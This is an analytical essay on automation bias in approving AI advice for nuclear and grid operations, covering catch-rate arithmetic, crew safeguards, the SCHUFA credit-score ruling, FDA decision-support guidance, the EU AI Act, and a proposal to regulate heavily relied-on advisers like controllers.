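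Experienced doctors have done much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

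The 2025 study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in radiography. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. A randomized trial also found automation bias among physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

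These results vary too much to give a single rate at which people catch a tool's mistakes. In their international report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people feel. They cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, which found that people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

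Some of the strongest evidence of automation bias also comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that matched their jobs, and these included all four studies that found none. This is encouraging for licensed operators, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. One plausible difference is how easily people could check the advice. The cadets could compare three visible features with a guide, while a mammogram is often ambiguous. Checking a sensor reading is more like the cadets' task, and finding the cause of a strange vibration is more like reading a mammogram.

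### When an imperfect check makes things worse

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases and the person who approves its advice catches a share c of those errors. If the person never rejects good advice, the share of decisions that are wrong is e × (1 − c), so the catch rate matters more when the tool is wrong more often.

For routine decisions, suppose the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the person approving its advice catches 30% of its errors, and people working without the tool would be wrong 5% of the time. Then 2% × 0.7 = 1.4% of decisions are wrong, compared with 5% without the tool. In rare upsets, suppose the tool is wrong 30% of the time because it has seen few similar cases, and people alone would be wrong 10% of the time. With the same catch rate, 30% × 0.7 = 21% of decisions are wrong, about twice as many as without the tool.

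| Share of the tool's errors caught | Wrong decisions, routine | Wrong decisions, rare upsets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 30% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 21% |
| Two-thirds | 0.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% |
| People working without the tool | 5.0% | 10% |

In upsets, the tool does harm if the people approving its advice catch less than 1 − u/e of its errors, where u is the error rate of people working alone and e is the tool's error rate. Here that threshold is 1 − 10/30, or two-thirds. Skitka's students who worked with an aid caught 35% of its wrong instructions, and even those who had learned about the bias caught only 57%. In routine work, the tool outperforms people even when nobody checks it, so human approval adds little.

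A plant could easily miss this harm in its own statistics. If one decision in 100 comes during an upset, the average error rate is 1.6% with the tool and 5.05% without it, so the tool appears to remove two-thirds of all mistakes. But with these numbers, the tool does more harm than good if a mistake in an upset is more than about 32 times as harmful as a routine one. Misdiagnosing a coolant leak could easily be that much worse than misjudging the priority of a cracked sidewalk.

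The 30% figures are illustrative. The catch rate might rise in an upset, because obviously strange advice is easier to spot, or fall, because operators are busiest then. Counting good advice that people wrongly reject would make the tool look worse in both columns.

Proper checking could also make the tool useful in an upset. Operators who are right 90% of the time on their own and diagnose the fault before seeing the tool's answer would disagree with nearly all of its wrong answers. If they settled every disagreement correctly, about 3% of decisions would be wrong. In practice the figure would be higher, because the same faulty sensor can mislead both the operators and the tool.

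### The safeguards plants already use

A nuclear control room has several licensed operators with different duties, so it doesn't rely on one person's alertness. Since Three Mile Island, crews have also had a shift technical advisor, an engineering role meant to provide an independent view. Skitka's study of student pairs is weak evidence against this arrangement, because the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve and had no professional duty to challenge the first.

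Crew checks catch some errors better than others. A colleague who watches an operator reach for a switch can easily see whether it is the right one. But if the whole crew has read the same diagnosis on the same screen, a second opinion may only repeat it. Researchers at Halden were concerned enough about crews talking themselves into agreement to ask operators about it in *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators’ Perception of Groupthink* (2024).

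Written procedures are a stronger defence in an emergency. After Three Mile Island, plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure or low water level, so operators can protect the core before they know what has broken. A wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser does less harm if the crew's next step depends on a pressure gauge. Crews tend to follow these procedures. Andersen's (2018) *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* reanalyzes a 2014 Halden experiment in which crews had to go beyond the procedures to get the best result. Most of them still put strict adherence first. That habit would protect a plant from much bad advice, but crews would have the least protection in unusual situations that the procedures don't cover, which is where an adviser seems most useful. Engineers and planners who decide when to repair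 a pump have no comparable procedures.

Independent indications are necessary, but they do not by themselves stop people from following bad advice. Skitka's students knew that the gauges on the same screen were perfectly reliable, but still followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. The preference for the computer disappeared in her reactor scenario, which put the conflicting readings directly in front of people. A screen that shows an adviser's diagnosis could therefore also show the two or three qualified readings that would contradict it if it were wrong.

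A second calculation can also limit what the tool displays. Abbas and colleagues' system showed the operator an exact control setting only if that setting fell within a range calculated by a simpler model that experts had built. Otherwise, it showed the range.

The nuclear industry has an advantage over most others in simulator training. The NRC requires plants to have simulators for operating tests and refresher training, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*, so trainers already have a place to test crews with wrong recommendations. They could also include cases where the tool stays silent during a fault, because Skitka's lessons did not reduce omission errors.

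Accountability is less dependable. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their performance reduced automation bias. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried something similar with pilots of highly automated aircraft, the accountability they imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered confirming signals that had never appeared. If the same is true of operators, requiring a signature on an approval form will not make a careless reviewer check more carefully, and even an honest reviewer's account after an event may overstate how much was checked.

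### When approval is a real check

Time to respond, evidence from outside the tool and regular checks that do not depend on its alerts are the minimum. The experiments suggest three further conditions:

- The person reaches at least a rough judgement before seeing the tool's answer, or sees the contrary evidence together with it.
- Rejecting the advice takes no more effort than accepting it, and does not require a written defence that accepting does not.
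- The crew's measured catch rate is above the break-even point in the situations where the tool is weakest.

The first condition takes time, so a plant could reserve it for decisions where a mistake would matter. An engineer might diagnose every fault in an emergency pump before opening the software's report, but simply accept its advice on lighting and office ventilation.

The last condition is the hardest to show. Suppose trainers slip 20 wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and crews catch 14, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, which is too wide to show whether crews met the two-thirds needed in the example above. If crews caught 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. A plant with six crews, each facing four such tests a year, would need about four years to reach 100 tests, and results from the same crew would not be fully independent.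 Plants that use the same tool could reach 100 much sooner by pooling results separately for each version of the tool. Crews who know that trainers plant errors may also look harder in the simulator than on a quiet night shift, so the measured rate is probably close to the best the plant can expect.

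## How other laws treat advice that people usually follow

None of the nuclear and grid rules described so far depends on how often staff follow a tool's advice. Lawmakers and judges in other fields have had to decide how to treat software that only advises the person making a decision. In a case about credit scores, a European court looked at how lenders used the software's output. The US regulator of medical software considers whether a doctor could check the advice. Under the EU's AI Act, the treatment of software depends heavily on the purpose its maker intends.

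### A credit score as a decision

The European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her its data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

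Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges considered the article's three conditions in turn:

1. **There must be a decision.** The regulation does not define the word, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says that a decision may include "a measure" affecting someone. The Court held that the concept was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
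2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the article expressly includes.
3. **The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the court treated the score as the decision, it did not have to examine whether anyone at the bank had properly reviewed the application. The bank's behaviour mattered only under the third condition, as evidence of the score's effect. The judgment therefore does not settle how much human review would turn an automated decision into a human one.

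The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe it to her but could not provide it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. Two companies could then avoid the rules by dividing the work between them.

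Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was a valid authorization. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the judgment also left them to establish whether the score played a determining role in OQ's own case.

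The Court's concern about the gap applies well to nuclear plants. The vendor of a diagnostic model can say the plant's engineer makes the decision, but the engineer may not know how the model reached its diagnosis. If an inspector asks why a pump stayed in service, the engineer can explain why the diagnosis seemed plausible, but only the vendor can explain how the model produced it. Under the NRC's defect-reporting rules, the vendor must report errors only if the plant bought the output as a safety-related analysis. A regulator could adopt only this part of the Court's reasoning and require whichever company holds the information to provide it.

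The rest of Article 22 would not transfer well. It protects individuals from decisions about themselves, not the public from a bad decision about a pump. Its general ban would also require a plant to get special authorization to use the diagnostic tool its engineers trusted most.

Heavy use is also weaker evidence of a problem when the users are experts. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and two teams each follow 970 of them. The first team rejects exactly the 30 wrong ones. The second rejects 30 at random, so it catches about one error and follows the other 29. Both teams follow the tool 97% of the time, so a rule based on that figure would treat them alike. This difference mattered less in the credit case, because the applicant has a right to an explanation and to human intervention even when the score is accurate.

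The finding about banks also concerned only low scores. Plant staff might investigate most alerts carefully yet accept nearly every recommendation to leave equipment alone. An average acceptance rate across both kinds of advice would hide the second habit, which is more dangerous.

Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that it is less clear that a score can count as a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Such a description can be checked against a bank's records of scores and refusals, but a plant that doesn't record its tool's recommendations has no similar evidence. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that regulators have indicated the ruling may extend to other industries. Article 22 would still limit it to decisions about people.

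### Medical advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises doctors depends largely on whether they can check the advice. Software that counts as a medical device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

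1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

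A health care professional here means someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. Software that advises patients is therefore always a device, though the FDA doesn't enforce the rules against every such product.

The fourth criterion is close to a test of reliance, but it concerns the maker's intent rather than whether doctors actually rely on the software. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers state who the software is for and what data it needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the output should show the facts relevant to the recommendation and flag any missing data. The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways.

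In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends follow-up options after a mammogram, such as further imaging. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the advice. The FDA still considers the software a device, because the doctor cannot tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the maker kept its development and test data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

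#### Automation bias in the 2022 guidance

In a 2019 draft, the FDA proposed to classify software partly by whether it "drives" or "informs" treatment. It dropped this distinction in its final guidance of September 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). It instead considered two features of the software's use that make automation bias more likely.

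The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* listed two features, either of which made software fail Criterion 3 because the FDA regarded it as directing the doctor's judgement rather than supporting it. The first was giving a single answer. The FDA argued that a doctor is more likely to accept one specific output as correct than to accept an item from a list without considering the others. Even a score for a patient's risk of a specific disease counted as a single answer. The second feature was urgency, because a doctor in a hurry cannot adequately consider other information.

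Makers of such software objected that the FDA had gone further than Congress intended. According to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argued that the FDA had added a test of urgency that was not in the law, and that this and other additions hampered developers and doctors.

#### The 2026 revision

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted that the agency had not asked for public comment, which they called unusual for changes of this size.

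The FDA moved urgency out of Criterion 3 and now considers it, along with the level of automation, only under Criterion 4. It mistakenly left one reference to urgency under Criterion 3 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The change makes little practical difference, because software must meet all four criteria and software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth. But it makes the FDA's position easier to defend legally, since the time available clearly affects whether anyone can independently review a recommendation.

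The FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation changed more. The agency will no longer enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also deleted its argument that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will decide when only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the revision was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

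The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but it has given examples. It would not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if it predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

#### The medical test applied to plants and grids

The medical rule fits a control room better than the credit ruling does, because it deals with advice to trained professionals who answer for their decisions. The FDA does not assume that training protects them from automation bias. Its reasoning about urgency also fits the flooding pump room, where the adviser's mistake determined the outcome only when the operator had too little time to recover from it.

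If a regulator applied the four criteria to AI tools in the power industry, treating sensor data like medical signals and engineering documents like medical records, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistant, for planned work | Exempt | The engineer has time to read the cited sources |
| Document assistant, in an emergency | Regulated | The operator has no time to read them |
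| Diagnosis from live sensor data | Regulated | The tool analyzes a signal, however much time the engineer has |
| Day-ahead load forecast | Probably regulated | The tool analyzes repeated meter readings |
| Recommender of switching actions | Regulated | The tool analyzes signals, and the operator may have only minutes |
| Defect-report ratings that a reviewer approves | Regulated in 2022, perhaps not in 2026 | The tool gives a single answer, but no report needs an immediate decision |

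The first criterion could fit badly, as the load forecast shows. Forecasts are easy to check afterwards, but this one would be regulated because of the kind of data it uses. The FDA acknowledges that there is no sharp line between a single measurement and a signal. It treats one blood sugar result from a laboratory as information, but readings from a continuous monitor as a signal. By analogy, software that read a vibration sensor directly would be regulated, but software that read a technician's monthly vibration reports would be exempt, even if engineers relied on it more.

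The criterion would be more useful for monitoring software that gives no alert when it misses a fault. The fourth criterion hardly applies in that case because the software has made no recommendation to review, but a test based on the input would still cover the software.

The FDA's idea of time pressure is too narrow for the defect reports. A reviewer who must approve 400 ratings in a shift does not have time to check each one, even though no single report is urgent. The fourth criterion does not limit how many recommendations one person handles.

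Understanding the basis of a recommendation may also matter less in a plant than in a clinic. A doctor can check many recommendations by reading the guideline behind them. An engineer may be unable to follow how a neural network predicted a bearing failure, but can send a technician to measure the bearing. The plant could then check the conclusion well even though the tool failed the fourth criterion. Conversely, a diagnosis with a clear explanation and full citations may rest on a faulty sensor that nobody can check in time.

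The FDA also deals mainly with the companies that make medical software, while the NRC and FERC oversee the companies that use the tools. They could still require plants and grid companies to get from vendors the information the FDA recommends, such as test results and lists of inputs. That information would not show how people use a tool after installation. A tool designed as a second opinion would pass the FDA's test even if operators later consulted it first.

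### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Act aims to encourage the use of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act with its recent amendments.

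The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act would matter to a European company such as France's RTE, but not to an American control room. The electricity category could also include AI in European nuclear plants, although Europe has separate laws on reactor safety.

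These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. For the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so software for a grid control room would normally have to comply from then. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, give the same dates.

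Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could install a control-room adviser in 2027 and use it for years without meeting those duties. If the adviser retrained every morning, as ERCOT's forecasting models do, the company and its regulator might disagree about when its design had changed significantly.

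#### Whether a control-room adviser is a safety component

Under the Act, AI is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure or malfunction can endanger people's health and safety or property. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the first condition to systems whose provider, usually the software's maker, intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that serves only to assist users or optimize performance has no safety function.

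The second route limits this exclusion. According to the European Parliament, tools that only assist users or optimize performance avoid the high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, also distinguishes assistance tools from systems whose failure could endanger people.

An earlier recital in the Act describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A monitor can inform people and leave the action to them, so software can qualify as a safety component without controlling anything.

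Among the grid tools, contingency analysis is the most likely to count as a safety component, because it exists to prevent overloads and the network can run without it, as it did for several hours in 2003. A neural network that replaced part of the calculation would probably qualify, even though it only advises.

Software that recommends switching actions is harder to classify. It has a safety function if its vendor sells it as a way to prevent overloads. If the vendor instead sells it as a way to reduce congestion costs, it looks like performance optimization, and its status depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone.

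A grid company could argue that a recommender is not a safety component, because an operator can reject a bad recommendation and protective relays will disconnect an overloaded line. A regulator could reply that large blackouts spread through disconnected lines and endanger people who depend on powered medical equipment. The company's argument depends on operators catching the recommender's mistakes. If they usually do not, the recommender should count as a safety component, whatever the vendor calls it.

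A day-ahead forecast and a chatbot that summarizes procedures are less likely to qualify, since vendors can easily describe the forecast as optimization and the chatbot as user assistance. The chatbot would be more likely to qualify if operators used it to restore power to a dead substation, because an omitted step could then injure someone.

#### Exemptions for preparatory work

Even a system listed in Annex III can escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3). The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It is available to AI that does one of four things:

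- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment relevant to one of the listed uses.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. The exemption does not cover AI that profiles people, so it could not apply to a credit score like SCHUFA's.

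For other systems, the AI Act's exemption comes close to the argument that the CJEU rejected in the credit case. The Court refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory act because lenders relied on it so heavily, whereas under the AI Act, preparatory work can be a reason for lighter treatment. A program that ranks alarms arguably does preparatory work, since the operators still assess the situation, but it also strongly influences their decisions. The requirement of no significant risk should keep such a program out of the exemption. However, the provider makes the first judgement, and a regulator may not examine it until something goes wrong.

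The exemption should matter little for control rooms, because software whose failure endangers people almost certainly poses a significant risk. The exemption's larger effect may be to encourage vendors to describe their tools in terms of the four tasks.

#### Human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws on software because it names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

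A certified system operator already has the training and the authority, so Article 14 would change the operator's position less than the vendor's. The vendor would have to design for oversight and explain the tool's weaknesses, which no NERC standard specifically requires vendors to do. However, the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. Skitka's experiments with students also suggest that awareness is a limited safeguard.

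The power to stop an AI system is more useful when the system controls equipment than when it gives advice, because a crew that can no longer diagnose faults unaided still needs the advice. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for electricity. Grid operators often have too little time for a second review, but a company could require one for switching plans prepared a week ahead.

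The Act's record-keeping duties would be the easiest part to adopt. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An American version would have to require companies to keep logs longer, because audits of the main grid operators are about three years apart. The logs would have to record the operator's response as well as the tool's output, so that an auditor could see how long the operator had the recommendation before accepting it and whether they opened any other display in that time.

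## Should heavy reliance count as control?

A regulator might find from a log that operators accept almost every recommendation within seconds of seeing it, and would then have to decide whether the rules should treat the tool differently. One proposal is that when a tool's output in practice settles a decision that affects safety, the regulator should treat the tool as if it had made the decision.

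### What the proposal would require

A decision affects safety if a wrong choice could disable safety equipment, delay its use or make an accident more likely. A tool has de facto control over a decision that a person formally makes if people would usually follow its output even when it was wrong, either because they didn't check it or because they had no time to. The regulator would then apply the rules for an automatic device that did the same job.

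*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), by a working group of industrial control system suppliers, describes a tool that would be a test case for the proposal. During an accident, generative AI would monitor a reactor's safety readings and determine which operating conditions were acceptable. The shift technical advisor would use the tool to support the operators, but it could not take any action itself.

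If the advisor passed on the tool's answers unchanged, the proposal would require the plant to treat the tool like an automatic system that set those operating limits. The plant would have to evaluate the tool under the change rule, probably apply for a licence amendment, and meet the Appendix B quality assurance criteria if the limits governed safety-related equipment. A language model would have difficulty meeting these requirements, so the proposal would come close to banning the tool. Because the proposal regulates how a tool is used, the same software could stay outside these rules if the advisor worked out the limits first and then used it to look for mistakes.

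Grid companies install most control software without outside approval, so there are fewer existing reviews that the proposal could extend. The closest is the review required by NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, which are automatic systems that, for example, disconnect a generator when a certain line fails. A reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before the company puts it into service. A program whose switching recommendations operators always followed could go through a similar review.

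### Who holds this view, and who opposes it

Several writers support part of the proposal. *Graded Autonomy Tiers*, an unsigned outline on a personal website, sorts AI in nuclear operations into passive displays, advice in normal operation, and advice in abnormal conditions and emergencies, with more review required at each tier. But the tiers depend on what the tool is for, so a tool that gives emergency advice would get the same review whether or not crews followed the advice.

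Andreas Bye, of the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) as the functions that directly influence a plant's state in real time, and he counts the operators as part of it. He argues that if an AI system gives operators live advice, regulators should treat it as an advisory system inside the loop, even if it began as a tool for searching old event reports. He would base the requirements on who uses the output and for what. He doesn't say that an adviser that operators rely on should meet the same rules as a controller.

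The suppliers draw the line elsewhere. Their working group, which the International Society of Automation hosted without adopting its views, supported research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The suppliers propose a "bright line" that bars generative AI from acting on its own in the most critical systems. It could guide operators through conversation, as long as a person, whom they call the "command broker", makes the decision. They would let conventional machine learning act on its own even there, because engineers can test it more fully. The suppliers sell such products, but their position is common. HSI, the training company, similarly advises grid companies to connect AI in an advisory mode so operators can review recommendations "without giving up control".

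The suppliers' position is less settled than it appears, because they also write that regulators should restrict AI that "supports or controls" safety-related applications. A conversational guide for operators surely supports those applications.

Official guidance falls between the two camps. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries, covers AI in computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these models can invent plausible falsehoods that mislead decision-makers. That reason applies to advice as much as to automatic control, yet the agencies also list recommendations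 to operators among the uses of AI. If regulators adopted both the agencies' sentence and the reliance proposal, a company could not use a language model for a safety decision in which operators usually followed the model's advice.

### The case for the proposal

None of these writers makes the following argument in full, so it is a reconstruction:

1. Regulators examine a controller closely because its mistakes can affect the plant or grid directly.
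2. An adviser's mistake has the same effect whenever a person accepts it and acts on it.
3. If people accept nearly all of an adviser's mistakes, those mistakes take effect nearly as often as a controller's would.
4. Two systems that cause the same harm equally often deserve the same scrutiny.

Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 decisions. If it acts as a controller, all 20 mistakes take effect. If it only advises, 18 take effect when users accept 90% of its wrong advice, and 2 when they accept 10%. The adviser whose users accept 90% is much closer to the controller than to the other adviser, but current rules usually group the two advisers together.

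An adviser can also be harder to test than a controller. Bye explains that engineers can confine a program that only controls the level in a tank. They limit its inputs and outputs, test it for that one job, and rely on a separate shutdown system if it fails. A conversational adviser may recommend almost anything, and an operator can carry out its advice on any equipment in the control room.

The suppliers give an example that supports the opposing view. In their fictional case, an operator called Jim manages local energy sources for a distribution company. An AI assistant uses a forecast made the day before to advise him how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. Jim follows the advice, but the forecast is wrong, and the local line overloads and disconnects, cutting power to the area. The suppliers note that the assistant could also have set the limit by itself. The same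 forecast would then have caused the same outage, although only the automatic version would meet the suppliers' threshold for control.

Jim's case is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does suggest a cheaper remedy than a licence. The suppliers conclude that the company could have prevented the outage by linking Jim's system to live readings from the line, with software checks on the limits he set. That would have protected the line from bad decisions by either Jim or the AI.

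### Objections and replies

Operators already rely on instruments they can't verify at every moment, but reliability is one reason to treat AI differently. Bye observes that AI engineers may talk about correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Developers can also largely validate conventional machine learning to give the same output for the same input, but there is always a chance that a language model will invent something. Unlike a gauge, which reports one quantity, an AI adviser also selects what to mention and proposes what to do.

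The comparison still counts against part of the proposal. Regulators have responded to reliance on instruments. For example, they require plants to qualify certain monitors that operators need after an accident, but they regulate these monitors as instruments, not controllers. They could treat an adviser similarly by requiring accuracy tests, independent readings to compare it with, and a clear sign when it is out of service. *Report 3*, a summary on the same website as the tiers, adds that an AI display should look unmistakably different from qualified instruments.

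Reliance also varies between crews and over time, which makes it a poor basis for a licence. Suppose a rule treated a tool as in control if any crew accepted more than five of ten pieces of wrong advice that trainers planted in simulator sessions. A crew that accepts 40% of wrong advice on average would exceed that limit by chance about one time in six. With six such crews, the chance that at least one would exceed it is about two in three, even though each accepts only 40% on average.

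A regulator could avoid this problem by classifying the tool before installation, based on its expected use, and reconsidering the classification in light of later test results. The NRC already licenses plants whose safety depends on people who perform differently from one another. It manages this variation with examinations, refresher training and checks that crews can complete important actions in time.

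The objection about the burden of review is harder to answer, because heavy review may keep out tools that reduce error. The tool in the earlier example lowers the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 1.4% in routine work but raises it from 10% to 21% in rare upsets. With the tool, a plant that makes 990 routine decisions and 10 upset decisions a year would make about 36 fewer mistakes in routine work and about one more in upsets. If the NRC took a year to review the tool, the delay would prevent about one mistake in upsets but allow about 36 in routine work.

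That might be worthwhile if the one mistake was misdiagnosing a coolant leak. But the plant could get nearly all of the benefit sooner by using the tool for routine work now and seeking review only for its use in upsets. This works if the company can keep the two uses separate. Operators who have consulted an adviser every day for a year may well consult it in an emergency too, so the company would have to switch it off or limit what it displays then.

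Supporters of the present rules can also argue that a licensed operator is already accountable. The CISA agencies agree that "humans are responsible for functional safety". Accountability determines who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't give an operator the time or evidence to avoid it. The argument also doesn't cover engineers and planners, who don't need an operator's licence.

A stronger version of the accountability objection is that if the law treats a decision as the tool's, operators may feel less responsible for it and make more mistakes, as some of Skitka's students did. A regulator who adopted the proposal should therefore add duties for the company and the vendor without removing any from the operator, as the rules for qualified instruments do.

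Finally, a reliance test may encourage token disagreement. If a rule flagged reviewers who accepted more than 99% of a tool's recommendations, a reviewer could avoid being flagged by rejecting two in every hundred at random, which would catch almost no errors. Reviewers could get around any rule based on how often they agree with a tool in the same way, so the proposal needs a different measure.

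### Why agreement is the wrong measure

If a tool is right 99% of the time, a careful user will follow it about 99% of the time. The agreement rate depends on three quantities:

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − r) + e × a

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *r* is the share of good advice that the user rejects, and *a* is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The value of *a* shows whether the user catches mistakes, but it has little effect on agreement when *e* is small. If *e* is 1%, agreement rises by only one percentage point as *a* goes from 0 to 100%.

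| Reviewer | Wrong advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 10% | 0.5% | 98.6% |
| Objects at random | 98.6% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An inspector who looked only at the approval log could not tell the careful reviewer from the one who objects at random. If trainers gave each of them 20 wrong recommendations mixed with 80 good ones, the careful reviewer would accept about 2 of the wrong ones and the random objector nearly all 20. Twenty wrong recommendations are too few to measure precisely how often a reviewer catches errors, but they are easily enough to distinguish people who check from people who don't. Trainers should also count how many of the 80 good recommendations each reviewer rejects, because someone who suspects a test could pass by rejecting everything.

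#### Reliance and harm

People also make mistakes without advice, so a full test needs a comparison. Suppose trainers simulate the same kind of plant fault with many crews, who receive no advice, correct advice or wrong advice. The crews take the wrong action in 15% of runs with no advice, 5% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice raises the share of wrong actions by 45 percentage points compared with no advice. This increase is a direct measure of reliance, and a regulator could use it to define "settles". If the increase were close to zero, the tool would hardly affect the decision, and if it were 85 points, crews would always do what the tool told them.

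These crews rely heavily on the tool, but whether it does harm depends on how often it is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of such faults, the share of wrong actions is:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

This is about half the 15% for crews working on their own. If the tool is wrong in 25% of such faults, the share is 18.75%, so the crews would do better without the tool. The break-even error rate is about 18%.

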